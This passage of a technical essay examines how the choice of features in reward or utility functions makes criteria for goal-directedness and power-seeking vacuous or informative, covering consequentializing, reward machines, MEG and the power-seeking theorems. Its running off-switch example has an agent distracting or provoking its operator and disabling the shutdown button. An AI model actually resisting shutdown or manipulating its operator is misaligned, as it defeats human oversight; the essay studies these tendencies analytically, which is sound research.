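Mamou thinks the whole problem lies outside decision theory. Decision theory tests whether preferences are consistent, assuming that the description of the options already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can say that cowardice matters to him or that it doesn't, but not both. Deciding which description is correct belongs to a separate theory of representation. Mamou separates the two theories because otherwise we couldn't tell a bad decision from a bad description. For example, many people told that a disease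 threatens 600 lives prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but prefer the gamble when the certain option is described as 400 people dying. They are inconsistent only if "200 are saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome.

Mamou is right that the axioms don't specify their own inputs. But Herb does care which shares are next to Fiat on the list, so a description that includes everything he cares about makes him transitive. As Filipović points out, the agent's interests then determine both what counts as an outcome and how the outcomes are ranked, and there is little reason to expect the two to conflict. A criterion whose feature set is "whatever the agent cares about" has the same weakness, because nearly any behaviour will satisfy it once we attribute the right concerns to the agent.

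### Turning every moral theory into consequentialism

Moral philosophers have a similar argument about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available act has a better outcome. Critics object that it sometimes permits breaking promises or killing innocent people. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, answers such objections by ranking outcomes according to whatever counts as relevant to right and wrong in the rival theory. For example, if breaking promises is wrong, outcomes that contain broken promises are worse.

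The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical version of the recipe. An act's outcome includes everything that would be true if the agent performed it, including the act itself. We rank the outcome of every act that the rival theory permits above the outcomes of the available acts that it forbids. This ranking is a lookup reward for a moral theory. Some philosophers conclude from the recipe that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is empty. Portmore claims only that the recipe works for plausible theories. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists several others who agree with him, but Hurley argues that the recipe fails even for Kantian and Aristotelian ethics if the result has to be a substantive form of consequentialism.

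The recipe runs into trouble when everyone has to share one ranking. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, borrows an example in which Hans, Franz and Jens must each decide whether to kill someone in order to stop the other two from killing. Suppose that killing is wrong even then:

- Hans must not kill, so Jens and Franz both killing is better than Hans killing alone.
- Fewer killings are better, so Hans killing alone is better than Hans and Franz both killing.
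- Jens must not kill, so Hans and Franz both killing is better than Jens killing alone.
- Fewer killings are better, so Jens killing alone is better than Jens and Franz both killing.

This is a circle, like Maurice's. The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking, in which killings by that person are especially bad. Portmore adds that the rankings may also have to vary over time.

### Requiring one ranking for all situations

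Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, asks what consequentialism excludes if we don't allow this. Brown represents a moral theory by a function R. If agent i can bring about any of a finite set A of possible worlds, then Rᵢ(A) is the set of worlds that the theory permits i to choose. The theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of all possible worlds makes Rᵢ(A) the top-ranked worlds in A, for every agent and every set. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

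- **Agent neutrality:** Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) for any two agents i and j.
- **No moral dilemmas:** Rᵢ(A) is never empty.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, then y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

A ranking clearly implies the conditions. For the converse, say that y is at least as good as x if y is right when they are the only two options. The main step is to show that this ranking is transitive. Suppose y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then z is wrong and x is right in a choice between those two, so by dominance z is wrong in a choice among all three. If y were right in the three-way choice, dominance would make z wrong in a choice between y and z, contrary to our assumption. If x were right and y wrong in the three-way choice, dominance would make y wrong in a choice between x and y, also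 contrary to our assumption. So all three are wrong, which is a dilemma.

These conditions exclude many theories. With one agent and three worlds, there are 189 possible theories without dilemmas (3 non-empty sets of right options for each of the three pairs, and 7 for the triple). Only 13 of them fit a ranking of the worlds, even if ties are allowed.

These conditions also exclude theories that people hold. The view that you must not violate a right, even to prevent more violations by others, breaks agent neutrality. Absolute prohibitions create dilemmas when every available act breaks one of them. Dominance excludes satisficing, the view that an outcome only has to be good enough. Suppose an outcome is good enough if it has at least 80% of the well-being in the best available one. If the available outcomes have well-being 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so you may choose 100 but not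 80. If 60 replaces 120, the threshold falls to 80, so you may choose either 100 or 80. Brown welcomes these exclusions because they show that consequentialism has content. Someone who rejects consequentialism can deny that there is a single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise.

Brown's argument works only if the same outcome can occur in more than one situation. He assumes that any agent could face any set of worlds, and admits that this is unrealistic. If you and I could never bring about the same world, agent neutrality excludes nothing. Dominance has the same weakness. If a full description of a world includes the options the agent turned down, no world belongs to two different sets of options, and each of the 189 theories fits some ranking.

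Howard's reply to Brown uses this by keeping one ranking for everyone but distinguishing outcomes by how they appear to the agent. Lois Lane, who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, has reason to phone Superman rather than Clark, although the same man will come. Similarly, "I kill someone" and "Franz kills someone" are different outcomes for Franz, even if they describe the same event, and only Franz can think the first about Franz. A shared ranking can put "I kill someone" below "two other people kill someone", which gives each person a reason not to kill. In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Dougherty (2011) also argues that theories with such prohibitions can be agent-neutral.

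So requiring a single ranking is not a substitute for deciding what counts as the same outcome. The two restrictions also exclude different things. Suppose that the agent in the off-switch example faces the same choice on Monday and on Tuesday, and commits in advance to an action for each day. It has 16 possible plans. The number that can be uniquely optimal is:

| The reward may depend on | A separate ranking for each day | One ranking for both days |
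|---|---|---|
| end state and log | 16 | 4 |
| end state alone | 4 | 2 |

Requiring one ranking rules out every plan that takes different actions on the two days. It still allows the plan that disables the button on both days, because it requires only consistency. Removing the log from the feature set does restrict which actions can be best, but it rules out Leave and still allows Disable, so the reduced feature set omits a difference that matters.

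A single ranking also excludes agents with a good reason to act differently on the two days. For example, the operator might ask the agent to jam the button on Tuesday while an engineer repairs the machine. We can allow for that agent by adding the request to the description of the outcome, but then we have to decide which other circumstances to add.

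## Deciding how much of the history a reward may use

If the operator asks the agent on Monday to jam the button on Tuesday, the agent has to act on a request from the day before. Most reward functions in reinforcement learning can't depend on earlier events. They use only the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, and are called Markov rewards. Leaving out the past helps keep a criterion from being trivially true, but it also makes some reasonable tasks impossible to express.

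### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who decides what she wants and then looks for a reward function that will get a learning agent, Bob, to do it. She can state her task in any of the three forms from the first section. A set of acceptable policies sorts all deterministic policies into good and bad. An ordering of policies may leave some pairs unranked. With an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a fixed length), Alice might ask Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or a halfway point in under twenty. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if it makes all of them, and only them, optimal. In a looser version, the good policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every bad one.

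The first section's example, where the agent should do different things in two states, can't be expressed, however Alice states it. Abel and colleagues call it the XOR case, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The earlier proof assumed that the agent's actions don't affect how long it spends in each state, but the result holds without that assumption. Whether an action is optimal in one state doesn't depend on which of the optimal actions the agent takes in the other. So if AB and BA are both optimal and the agent reaches both states, then A and B are both optimal in each state, and AA and BB are optimal too.

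Their other example fails for a different reason. Suppose that an agent that chooses B in its first state never reaches the second. Alice accepts only the policy "B in the first state, A in the second". This policy behaves just like "B in both", so every reward function gives the two the same value. Adding the past to the feature set doesn't help, because the two policies produce the same histories. The same problem arises in the off-switch example if two agents both choose Disable but only one would have shut down after a press. No reward function can rank one above the other, and an author who cares about the difference has to compare them in an environment where a press can still happen.

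A lookup reward on states and actions can make any single deterministic policy optimal, but it can fail to express what Alice wants when she would accept either of two policies. The same class of reward functions can therefore be large enough to make a criterion trivial and still be unable to express a task. In the XOR case, all four policies meet the criterion "some Markov reward makes this policy uniquely optimal", yet no Markov reward expresses what Alice wants.

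### How many tasks are missing

We can count exactly how many pairs of policies Alice can express if the reward may depend on state and action and every policy reaches every state. Each state then has a list of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses from these lists. With four states and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. Two of them can be the only optimal ones exactly when they differ in a single state. Each policy has 80 possible partners, of which 8 differ from it in one state, so Alice can express a tenth of all pairs.

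| Acceptable policies | Possible sets | Sets a Markov reward can express | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 100% |
| 2 | 3,240 | 324 | 10% |
| 3 | 85,320 | 108 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 1,663,740 | 486 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 25,621,596 | 0 | 0% |

Markov rewards can express 7⁴ = 2,401 of the roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible sets of acceptable policies. Nobody would ask for most of those sets, so the totals exaggerate the practical loss. The drop in the expressible share between sets of one policy and sets of two is a better indication of that loss, since people often don't mind which of two ways an agent does something.

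Abel and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions, to decide whether a Markov reward can express a task in a particular environment. The unknowns are the rewards, and a policy's value is a sum of them weighted by its visit counts. The algorithm looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and give a lower value to every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. It makes the gap between acceptable and unacceptable values as large as possible. If that gap is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward expresses the task.

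Checking the neighbours is enough because we can improve any policy one state at a time until it is optimal. A path of improvements from an unacceptable policy into the acceptable set must pass through a neighbour at least as good as the starting policy. With 81 policies, two of them acceptable, the algorithm checks at most 16 neighbours instead of all 79 unacceptable policies.

Abel and colleagues ran this algorithm on small random environments, by default with four states and three actions, and sampled 200 sets of acceptable policies for each data point. In nearly all settings, some of the sampled sets were impossible to express. The looser version of the task was expressible more often than the strict one. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew, and it fell most strikingly as the acceptable policies became more different from one another, which fits the count above. They warn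 that these trends may be specific to their environments.

They also computed a reward function for two very cautious policies in a small grid with a goal and a fire, and trained a standard learning algorithm on it 50 times. The algorithm quickly found one of the two policies, while the usual reward (+1 for the goal, −1 for the fire) led to slightly different behaviour. This is good evidence that the computed rewards work, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to specify a task, because someone had to supply the acceptable policies first.

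### Adding a finite memory

Reward machines, which can express the XOR task, add a limited amount of the past to the feature set. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one as a device with finitely many internal states. After every step, a labelling function lists which of a fixed set of events just happened. The events and the current internal state determine the next internal state and, in the simplest version, the reward. (In the general version, each internal state supplies a whole reward function on states and actions.)

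The standard example for reward machines is an agent that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) traces one successful history, in which the agent starts at position (4, 6) with the reward machine in the state "no coffee".

| Move | New position | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
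| right | (4, 6) | none | has coffee | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | has coffee | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | finished | 1 |

An agent that walks straight down from the start makes the same last two moves and should get nothing. A reward that depends only on position and action must be given to both agents for the last move or to neither. If we treat the position and the machine's state together as the state, the reward is Markov again, so standard learning algorithms work. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives this as the main attraction of reward machines.

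Any Markov reward is a reward machine with one internal state. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines can't express rewards that depend on an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a place. This limit doesn't rule out any policies when episodes are short and the author may pick the machine after seeing the policy. In the earlier example with three steps and two possible observations, seven internal states are enough to store everything the agent observed before the current step (one for the first step, two for the second and four for the third). The criterion "some reward machine makes this policy uniquely optimal" therefore admits all 16,384 policies. To make it exclude any of them, the author has to fix the machine, or at least the number of internal states, in advance.

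The labelling function needs the same care. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) notes that without suitable labels, reward machines can't represent even some Markov tasks, and proposes machines that need no separate labelling function. This saves the designer work, but somebody still has to decide which differences between observations the machine responds to. The log in the off-switch example is a labelling function with no label for distraction, so a machine that receives only log entries can't distinguish Distract from Leave, however much memory it has.

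Some extensions make no difference to a criterion. Ordinary reward machines give fixed rewards, and *Stochastic Reward Machines* adds machines whose rewards are random, for example because the purity of mined ore varies. The addition matters for learning a machine from noisy data, but it makes no additional policy optimal. A policy's value is an average, so replacing each random reward with its mean leaves every policy's value unchanged.

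### Adding the whole history

The first section described how Bowling and colleagues treat goals as preferences over histories, and the fifth axiom they need before a Markov reward is enough. They call it temporal γ-indifference. It is easy to see how the XOR task breaks it. Let t be "A in the first state", and let t′ be "B in the first state". After t the agent should choose B, and after t′ it should choose A. The axiom gives

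u(t followed by B) − u(t followed by A) = γ(t) [u(B) − u(A)]

and the same equation for t′. Since γ is never negative, the first preference requires u(B) > u(A), and the second requires the reverse.

The four other axioms are enough if the reward may use the whole history, but Bowling and colleagues observe that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. They also allow the history to be that of a designer whose observations differ from the agent's. A definition that lets the reward depend on the history therefore has to specify whether that history is the agent's or the designer's.

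*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this full class. It lets both the next observation and the reward depend on the entire history, and requires only that rewards be bounded. That is a sensible setting for a learning algorithm, which works with one reward function at a time. But a criterion of the form "there is a reward function" becomes trivially true over this class, because lookup rewards are bounded too.

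Even this class can't express every task. Suppose that an agent should finish as many jobs as possible while keeping the chance of damage at or below 10%. Plan X finishes 5 jobs and never causes damage. Plan Y finishes 10 but has a 20% chance of damage, which is over the limit, so X is better. Now suppose the agent flips a coin and carries out its plan on heads but does nothing on tails. Plan Y then finishes 5 jobs on average with a 10% chance of damage, which is allowed. Plan X finishes only 2.5 on average, so Y is now better, although we mixed both plans with the same alternative. This reversal breaks one of the four axioms, so no utility function over histories fits the task, however detailed the histories are. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal to show that their account doesn't cover goals with constraints.

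Risk aversion can be easier to handle. In another of their examples, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between receiving 0 and 1. If Alice penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the best policy is to choose the other number, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy, but a reward that depends on the first number does. An author should therefore find out which axiom a task breaks before adding features. More memory can fix a violation of the fifth axiom, but not the task with the damage limit.

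### Changing how the rewards combine

The alternative is to keep the rewards simple and change what the agent does with them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares eleven languages for goals by what they can express and how easily an algorithm can work with them. Both are advantages for someone building a learning system, but expressive power is also a drawback for someone writing a criterion, because it can make the criterion trivially true.

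*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* offers the most complete ranking. It compares 17 ways of stating an objective, and counts one as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can, in every environment. Reward machines, long-run average reward and linear temporal logic (formulas such as "eventually reach the office and never break anything") can each express something that the other two can't, so none of the three ranks above another. For example, temporal logic can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because each policy produces one history and the formula is either true or false of it, which allows only two ranks. Long-run average reward ignores anything that happens only at the start.

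Some of the methods near the top are so expressive because they encode the whole history or policy in numbers. One adds up Markov rewards over a history and then applies an arbitrary function, called a wrapper, to the total. Suppose A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and each step counts a tenth as much as the one before. The history A, B, A then has a total of 1.01, and the digits record what the agent did. The wrapper can decode the digits and assign any number to any history, so this method is exactly as expressive as a reward on whole histories. Another method uses several Markov rewards and applies the wrapper to their expected totals. If it can use one reward for every possible transition (48 of them with four states and three actions), the totals are the policy's visit counts. The wrapper can then assign 1 to one policy's counts and 0 to all others, which makes it a lookup reward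 for policies.

Wrapping expected reward in another function can make a criterion vacuous even with a tiny feature set. In the off-switch example, only Disable and Press can be uniquely optimal if reward depends only on the end state. But suppose we score each policy by −(x − 0.5)², where x is its chance of ending in Off. Leave scores 0, Distract about −0.2, and Disable and Press −0.25, so Leave is the best of the four actions. Replacing 0.5 with 0.05 makes Distract the best. In each case, random mixtures of actions with the same chance of Off tie with the best action. The corner test doesn't apply to these scores because it assumes that a policy's score is its expected reward.

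The paper acknowledges that some of its results depend on such technicalities, and says that people can game virtually any formal definition of an informal idea. It suggests repeating the comparison under restrictions, such as limited numerical precision, a cap on the number of reward functions, or wrappers that are continuous or monotonic. Requiring continuity would not help in the off-switch example, because the wrapper there is already smooth and still makes any of the four actions best. Requiring a strictly increasing wrapper on expected reward is more useful, because such a wrapper doesn't change any ranking and the criterion keeps whatever content it had.

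The ranking also assumes that policies depend only on the current state. If policies may also depend on the past, some methods near the top can no longer express everything that reward machines can, because two such policies can have the same visit counts and still earn different rewards from a reward machine.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient feature set

A reasonable rule is to use the smallest feature set that can express the intended task in every environment where the criterion will apply, and to fix that set before testing any policy. For the earlier agent with three steps and two observations, the first observation could be an instruction that the agent should follow throughout.

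| The reward may depend on | Policies that can be uniquely optimal | Is following the first instruction among them? |
|---|---|---|
| current observation and action | 4 | no |
| first observation and action | 4 | yes |
| first and current observation, action and step number | 1,024 | yes |
| the whole history | 16,384 | yes |

The first two feature sets are equally restrictive, but only the second suits the task. It admits four policies: following the instruction, doing the opposite, always taking one action, and always taking the other. The third also expresses the task but admits 1,020 other policies for no benefit.

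Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to find the smallest memory in a model of a consumer whose tastes depend on the past. We merge two histories if they end in the same physical state, if the consumer values every future plan equally after either, and if both conditions still hold after any further step the two share. Haskell proves under certain assumptions that any other memory that allows step-by-step evaluation must distinguish at least as much. For the agent with an instruction, the procedure would keep the first observation and drop the rest of the past. But it takes the preferences as given. If we apply it to the lookup reward of an agent that reacts to every detail of the past, it returns the whole history, so an author can't use it to judge whether the task was sensible.

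The rule covers every environment because a feature set can be sufficient in each of two environments separately but not in both together. Abel and colleagues give an example in which the agent should take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so a reward for being in state 1 works. In the other environment the effects are swapped, and only a reward for being in state 2 works. No single reward on states works in both environments, and a reward on states and actions does so only by listing the right actions.

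The order of work matters because an author can tailor a feature set as easily as a reward function. In the off-switch example, an author who wants to admit only Leave could let the reward depend only on whether the operator pressed the button. The operator does so with probability 0.5 under Leave, 0.05 under Distract and 0 under both Disable and Press, so only Leave can be uniquely optimal. But if the agent can also choose Provoke, which annoys the operator into pressing with probability 0.9 and leaves the log blank, then Provoke passes and Leave fails. Leave still fails if the reward can again use the end state and the full log, because its point lies between those of Distract and Provoke. To admit Leave, the author has to add a feature that records whether the agent influenced the operator, and then define what counts as influence.

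## Criteria for having a goal and for seeking power

A definition that forbids an agent from influencing its operator only when the influence serves a goal needs a criterion for having a goal. Optimality for some reward function is too weak a criterion, because every deterministic policy is optimal for its lookup reward, so this would give all of them goals. One reply to Shah, mentioned earlier, was to call a system goal-directed only if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

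### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

The calculation starts from a guess that the agent is pursuing a utility function U. Agents can pursue a goal well or badly, so for each average utility that some policy could achieve, we take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a family of predictions, one for each level of competence. For a single decision, they all have the form

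p(a) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of a).

At β = 0 the predicted agent chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. A negative β describes an agent that tends to choose badly. We pick the β that predicts the real agent best and compare the result with a purely random prediction:

MEG = average of [log p(action taken) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions and the logarithm is natural. If the agent makes several decisions, we add up the terms.

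MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, while that of a random prediction is log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

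A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. Anyone who objects to this can give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance.

Doubling every utility doesn't change MEG, because halving β cancels out the doubling. If β were fixed at 1, the reliable mouse's average log probability would be −0.13 under U and −0.018 under 2U, as if it wanted the cheese more under 2U, even though both describe the same goal. MEG is also zero for any utility function that the agent's actions cannot affect.

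If we don't know the agent's goal, we choose some target variables and take the highest MEG over all utility functions of those variables. The targets are a feature set, and they make a large difference:

| Mouse | Target: cheese obtained or not | Target: direction moved | Target: direction moved and position of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
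| moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the utility function can be a lookup reward, so every mouse that doesn't randomise gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, all deterministic policies have maximal goal-directedness with respect to their own actions if the class of utility functions is expressive enough. As the table shows, this requires a utility function that depends on what the agent observed as well as what it did.

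A language model's actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring how goal-directed it is with respect to its own text wouldn't be very insightful. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens, chooses each from 50,000 possibilities and never randomises. Its score is 100 × log 50,000, or about 1,082, whether the text is a careful plan or one word repeated. If the model does randomise, the score falls by exactly the amount of randomness. The test would measure how predictable the model is, which has little to do with goals.

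An evaluator needs a target outside the text, such as whether the model's code passes its tests or what a user believes after the conversation. The evaluator must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, because MEG can't be computed from a record of past behaviour. If the evaluator picks the wrong target, a strongly goal-directed system gets a low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy's goals.

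They also prove that if an agent's decisions affect a distant target only through some intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as high on those variables as on the target. For example, an agent that steers towards an outcome next week must score at least as high on the state of the world tomorrow. The reverse doesn't hold, so a high score is less informative when the target is closer to the agent's own actions.

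The off-switch example has four actions, so the maximum score is log 4 = 1.39.

| Action | MEG on end state | MEG on end state and log |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.04 | 1.39 |
| Distract | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| Disable | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Press | 1.39 | 1.39 |

A uniquely optimal policy always gets the maximum MEG of 1.39, so the corner test already identifies the policies with that score. MEG also gives a graded score to policies that fail the test. Distract almost always leads to Done, so it looks fairly goal-directed, while Leave looks close to random. Once the log is a target, all four actions meet the criterion "MEG is at least 1", so the criterion is vacuous for deterministic policies.

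### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets +10 in a goal square at the top right, −10 on a cliff along the top row, and −1 elsewhere. Wind pushes it up an extra square with probability 0.3. They scored each policy against the environment's real reward and against the best utility function over states they found using a small neural network.

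In one experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but chose at random on some share of its moves.

| Share of random choices | MEG on the real reward | MEG on the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should. The gap between them in the first row probably comes from how MEG models incompetence. In MEG's model, an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but this agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour. A flexible utility function can partly compensate for this mismatch.

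The other experiment used optimal policies and enlarged the goal from one square to four. As the goal grew, the score on the real reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. The overall fall is expected, because more policies reach a larger goal by accident, which makes reaching it weaker evidence of trying. The score on the best utility function found stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those.

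With a one-square goal, the best utility function found scored 34.3, less than the real reward's 37.8. A search over a class that contains the real reward should score at least as high, but the neural network can get stuck before it finds the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on the best possible score. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goal. The experiments also cover only a 40-square grid, and MacDermott and colleagues say the computation may be intractable in larger problems.

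### Penalising complicated utility functions

Leaving actions out of the target doesn't help if the states record them. The alternative, which MacDermott and colleagues mention in a footnote, is to allow any utility function but penalise complicated ones. They describe *Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018) as taking this approach. It uses a system's behaviour to compute the probability that the system is an agent pursuing some goal (with occasional random actions) and the probability that it is just a device. Each utility function gets a prior weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that computes the function.

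This helps with the agent from earlier that has 14 decision points. Its policy takes 14 bits to write down, and its lookup reward takes the same 14 bits plus some more for "give 1 for a match". Because the goal takes longer to describe than the behaviour it is meant to explain, a penalty on length will favour "device". But if a robot finds the exit from each of a thousand mazes, "it wants to reach the exit" is much shorter than a list of its moves, even if we add the length of a general planning program.

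The usual objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for the same behaviour differ in length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other. With enough data, this difference stops mattering. The maze robot's moves might take millions of bits to list, so an interpreter of a few thousand bits makes no difference. But for an agent with 14 bits of behaviour, the choice of language can determine the answer.

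We can even design a language in which a particular lookup reward is a one-bit command. The criterion "this policy is optimal for a utility function that is short in some language" is therefore just as vacuous as the one it was supposed to repair, so we have to choose the language before looking at the agent. That choice is easier to defend than a list of relevant features, because nobody has to decide what matters in each application. It still isn't neutral, because a goal like "the operator approves" is short only in a language that already has a word for approval. No general method finds the shortest program, so a practical test also has to use a substitute.

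Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid measuring the length of programs. They compare ways of generating a policy at random. One picks a policy directly, with all policies equally likely. Another picks a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it. A third does the same with a sparse reward function, which is close to zero except at a few states or transitions, so that doing well requires planning ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio

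G(π) = P(π | more goal-directed method) / P(π | less goal-directed method).

For the off-switch example, suppose we pick each reward uniformly between 0 and 1 and take the optimal action. Dividing each action's chance of being optimal by the 1/4 it gets from direct sampling gives:

| The reward may depend on | Leave | Distract | Disable | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end state | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
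| end state and log | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| the action itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This measure becomes less informative gradually. With the log added, every action can be optimal, but Disable is still optimal about twice as often as Leave. When the reward may depend directly on the action, all the ratios are 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish between the actions. Using sparse rewards helps in longer problems, because a lookup reward gives reward at every step and a sparse sampler will rarely produce one. But sparsity also depends on the representation, since a reward for being in one state is no longer sparse if we split that state into a hundred.

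Xu and Rivera can't calculate these ratios in large problems, so they train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. In random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, the most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could move to from the states it visited. Policies with high scores stayed in the same state less often and kept more moves available.

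They then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, using a training signal from one random token in each text, from ten, or from all of them. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could rank the three kinds of model by the sparsity of their training signal, even on an unseen dataset. This shows that the sparsity of a training signal can be detected from a model's activations. I don't think it shows much about goals, because a signal from one random token doesn't obviously require any more planning than a signal from all of them.

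### The power-seeking theorems

The clues in the small environments match a prediction in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The lead author, Alex Turner, also wrote the forum post on corrigibility mentioned earlier, and Shah is a co-author. Unlike MacDermott and colleagues, Turner and colleagues ask what we should expect an agent to do if all we know is that it is optimal for some reward function on states.

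They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. For a state s,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the most discounted reward an agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being there already, γ is the discount factor, and the average runs over possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

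Their theorems compare actions by the options they leave open. Suppose that the options after action a include a copy of the options after action b, meaning that we can swap some pairs of states and turn every option after b into an option after a. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions. Then, if we shuffle any reward function's values among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour a over b as favour b over a. Related results show that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one particular state forever. Shutdown is usually modelled as a state that the agent never leaves, so these agents tend to avoid it.

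The proof uses symmetry, which the off-switch example illustrates. Disable leads to Done and Press leads to Off. Swapping the rewards of Done and Off turns every reward function that favours Disable into one that favours Press, and vice versa, so neither action has an advantage. If the agent can choose between two jobs, A and B, when it is still running, there are three possible end states and six ways to rank them. Off is best in two rankings, and a job is best in the other four. Whenever Off is best, swapping its reward with A's gives a reward function for which A is best, and swapping it with B's gives one for which B is best. Disable is therefore better than Press in two thirds of the rankings, and with a hundred jobs it would be better in 100 out of 101.

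The result depends heavily on which features the utility function is allowed to use. Suppose the agent first chooses Press or Disable and then, on each of two days, issues a command to do job A or job B. If the agent is off, its commands have no effect. Nothing is random. We count the distinct histories available after each first action, then calculate the share of strict rankings in which the best history begins with Disable.

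| Utility may depend on | Distinct results after Press | Distinct results after Disable | Disable is better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| the final state | 1 | 2 | 67% of rankings |
| everything the agent observes | 1 | 4 | 80% of rankings |
| everything it observes and does | 4 | 4 | 50% of rankings |

The tendency gets much stronger in longer episodes when the rankings are over observations. With 50 days, there are 2⁵⁰ sequences of jobs and still only one way to be off, so all but about one in 10¹⁵ rankings favour Disable. When the rankings are over final states, the share that favours Disable stays at 67%.

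Adding the agent's actions removes the tendency completely. "Off, having commanded A and then B" counts as a different history from "Off, having commanded B and then A", even though the commands did nothing. Press therefore leads to as many histories as Disable, and we can pair each history that begins with Press with the one that begins with Disable and has the same later commands. Swapping the utilities within each pair turns every utility function that favours Disable into one that favours Press. An agent with a randomly chosen utility function over these histories will look as though it is acting at random.

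This argument works only if the record includes commands that a switched-off agent issues. If the record stops at shutdown, Press leads to one history again and the figure goes back to 80%. The argument can also fail when chance is involved. In the original off-switch example, Leave can end in two ways, so its value is an average of two utilities. An average is less likely than a single random number to be the highest of several.

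A commenter on TurnTrout's post observes that much of the force of such results comes from restricting what the utility function can consider. The same is true of the dispute about coherence. If we know only that an agent has coherent preferences, we have some reason to expect it to protect itself if those preferences are over final states, but none if they are over everything it observes and does.

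### From optimal policies to trained systems

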